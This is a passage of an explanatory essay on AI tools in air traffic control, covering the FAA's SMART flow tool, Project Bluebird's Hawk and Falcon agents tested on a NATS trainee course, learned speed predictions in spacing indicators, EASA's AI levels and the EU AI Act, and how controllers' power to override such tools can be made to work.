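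Zou and colleagues did not test whether controllers understand the plans. They distinguish between an algorithm that people can inspect and one that its users understand. The distinction would matter more on final approach, where a controller with an aircraft landing every 90 seconds has no time to read through the algorithm's search and would need a quick answer to a narrower question, such as which aircraft blocks the turn they would have preferred.

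The planner keeps the routes of aircraft already in the sector fixed and finds a route for the new one, so the controller has only one route to judge. A tool that replanned a whole stream of arrivals would be harder to overrule. If the controller turned one aircraft later than planned, the spacing of those behind it would change, and the controller would have to accept the rest of the plan or rebuild it.

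### The American flow tool

In September 2026, the FAA introduced SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a tool that plans on a much longer timescale. Limited use began around Washington on 21 September, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA staff can then consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days ahead.

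The FAA's description of SMART could cause confusion. Graham (2026), in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*, quotes the agency as saying that the tool will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Controllers normally use "conflict" to mean two aircraft on course to come too close. But a tool that looks for congestion hours or days ahead advises on traffic flow, and controllers still have to separate the aircraft when they arrive.

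Ryan reports that the FAA said SMART does not control aircraft and that agency staff must review its recommendations. Transportation Department officials also stressed that it would not replace human operators, according to Kavi and Demirjian (2026) in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*. They put the cost at $875 million and expected nationwide use by 2028.

The launch followed a midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025, and came as politicians of both parties were calling for limits on the AI industry. Rose (2026), in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, reported rising public anxiety about AI and interviewed the head of Air Space Intelligence, the company building the software. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about the launch. He later said a "good conversation" with the head of the FAA had eased some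 of his worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

The promise of human review is more credible for traffic flow than it would be for spacing. A traffic manager with several hours can question a forecast or ask a colleague, while a controller who notices a wrong target on final approach may have less than two minutes. That extra time helps only if reviewers can see why SMART recommends a change and are free to refuse it.

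A poor flow plan can still make an approach controller's job harder. If it sends 44 arrivals in an hour to a runway that can land 40, the last one waits about six minutes longer. The controller can keep those aircraft safely apart but cannot undo the plan that sent too many at once.

### Software that issues instructions

Project Bluebird, the British research project that includes NATS, has tested software that controls simulated aircraft without a person choosing the instructions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested it on the basic course that NATS gives trainee controllers. The course follows requirements set by the British regulator and uses a fictional en-route sector.

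They tested two programs, or agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon generates possible routes and improves them by mathematical optimisation. Each agent worked three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen, while instructors graded it. An assessor then decided whether it had met the standard in four areas:

| Agent and test | Met the standard in | Fell short in |
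|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass, so both agents failed. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, and neither did Hawk in its second test. Hawk failed on safety because the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six cases in which it had not ensured separation.

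To ensure separation, a controller gives instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose two aircraft are 30 miles apart and flying towards each other at the same height, each at 450 knots. They will reach the 5-mile minimum in 100 seconds. If an agent is due to turn one of them after a minute but stops working before then, a supervisor has to notice and act in what remains of the 100 seconds. If the agent had first put the aircraft at different heights, the supervisor could take over without rushing.

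A test that counted only gaps below the minimum would not have revealed this weakness, just as measuring only spacing accuracy would not reveal that a controller had failed to notice wrong target distances.

The grades seem reasonably dependable. In a separate check, at least seven instructors scored each of 19 recorded runs by trainees or agents. Their scores agreed moderately well, and equally so for both groups. But the exercises did not cover approach control, and the assessment left out radio communication. Neither agent learned its behaviour from data, so the results are also a poor guide to what newer kinds of AI could do.

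An agent of this kind would change the controller's job more than any indicator would. The controller would watch for mistakes instead of directing each aircraft, and complacency and poor awareness of the traffic are most likely in that kind of work.

### Machine learning behind the same mark

Software can also become harder to check without making more decisions. A separation delivery tool needs to predict how aircraft will slow down and how long they will stay on the runway. Developers can calculate these values from a table or fit a machine-learning model to past flights, and the controller sees the same mark either way.

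In the earlier example, an A320 follows a 747 that averages 105 knots over its last 4 miles. The final target distance (FTD) is 4.2 miles and the ITD is 5.2. A model might find that 747s from this airline usually land faster in such weather and predict 115 knots. Compression would then fall to about 0.5 miles and the ITD to 4.7. This saves half a mile of spacing if the prediction is right, but if the crew flies at 105 knots, the A320 ends up about 0.4 miles too close.

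The controller cannot tell which has happened until the 747 slows down. An engineer can find and correct a wrong speed in a table, but a model's prediction may depend on a combination of airline, weight, wind and time of day, so the engineer has to test the model across many flights to find its errors. The model may also become less accurate when an airline changes its procedures.

A model with a low average error could still do badly with, say, a rare aircraft type in a strong wind. The even error rate that De Petris and colleagues ask for would guard against that, but engineers have to check for it before the tool shows the mark.

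An error in the predicted runway time is easier to notice than an error in a predicted wake minimum. Suppose the radar minimum is 2.5 miles and the model predicts that the leader will leave the runway in 70 seconds, but it takes 80. At 130 knots, the follower should be 2.9 miles behind but is only 2.5. The tower controller can see the leader still on the runway and order a go-around. Nobody can see a wake in the same way, so an airport would need stronger evidence before relying on a model that predicted the wake minimum itself, as in the work by Frigerio and colleagues.

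Zou and colleagues expect it to be a long time before controllers can use learned methods to plan aircraft routes, because the methods are hard for regulators to certify and for controllers to trust. A model that only predicts a speed is a smaller step, and engineers can limit the effect of its errors with a buffer. But a tool that decides little can still be harder to inspect than a planner that proposes a whole route.

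### European rules for AI in aviation

The EU Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. By its definitions, spacing tools would probably fall into these levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Example in spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | An indicator that uses learned speed predictions |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | A learned tool that suggests a speed or turn |
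| 2A | Carries out actions as a person directs | Software that sends an instruction once the controller approves it |
| 2B | Decides and acts alongside a person who supervises | An agent that a controller watches and can overrule |
| 3 | Decides and acts with little or no supervision | An agent working without a controller |

An indicator that only applies fixed tables and formulas is ordinary software and would not need an AI level. Adding a learned model would put it in level 1A, even though the controller's job stays the same.

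The boundary between 1A and 1B is less clear in practice. An ITD mark is information about spacing, but a controller told to place every aircraft as close to it as possible may treat it as a decision. The Delft participants who followed the predicted path treated it in much the same way. A regulator who looks only at a tool's design could therefore underestimate how much it influences the controller.

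In November 2025, the agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which will not be binding until the authorities adopt them. They concern AI levels 1 and 2, so they would cover an indicator built with machine learning but not an AI agent working alone.

The EU's AI Act, a general law passed in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic, but not air traffic.

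The AI Act's oversight duty applies to air traffic control indirectly. The Act amended the EU's main aviation law, so the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those rules can cover air traffic management. Until they exist, a provider that adds a learned model to its indicator has to satisfy its regulator under the existing safety rules.

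### The power to override a tool

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for writing down who may do what during a shift, which a general right to override mostly leaves unspecified. In its air traffic control example, controllers and supervisors may immediately ignore or override a recommendation, and may disable a malfunctioning system. Controllers can also change part of a recommendation or ask a pilot or colleague to verify it.

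Other people oversee the software over a longer period. Engineers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected, and look for declining accuracy. Compliance staff check the system against the regulations and can suspend it. The example illustrates the template and is not a study of a real control room.

Separation indicators differ in some ways from tools that advise on more than distance. In the SESAR design, supervisors choose the operating mode, and a controller may be unable to switch off the marks for everyone. An indicator also gives the controller nothing to accept or reject, so a controller who distrusts a target just leaves more room. The records do not show whether the extra room was a decision or the result of an imprecise turn. To learn from these decisions, a provider would have to ask controllers to note their reasons, at least for a sample of flights.

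Gaube and colleagues also set out what an overseer needs. The right information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The person must then be able to act, with an action that still works in the time left. The faults from earlier examples fail at different points:

| Fault | Where oversight is likely to fail |
|---|---|
| Wrong aircraft type in the flight plan | The crew say the right type, but the controller may not notice |
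| Wind forecast out of date | The screen shows the current wind, but the controller has to work out its effect |
| Wrong pairwise minimum | The controller has no information that reveals the error |
| Any error found in the last 4 miles | Often only a go-around is left |

Better training might help with the first two faults, but not with the wrong minimum.

Controllers cannot check pairwise targets from memory. For these targets, Gaube and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control and mention backup systems that let aircraft land when the main ones fail. A controller with a wrong pairwise target has responsibility "but not the agency" to prevent harm, an arrangement Gaube and colleagues warn about elsewhere.
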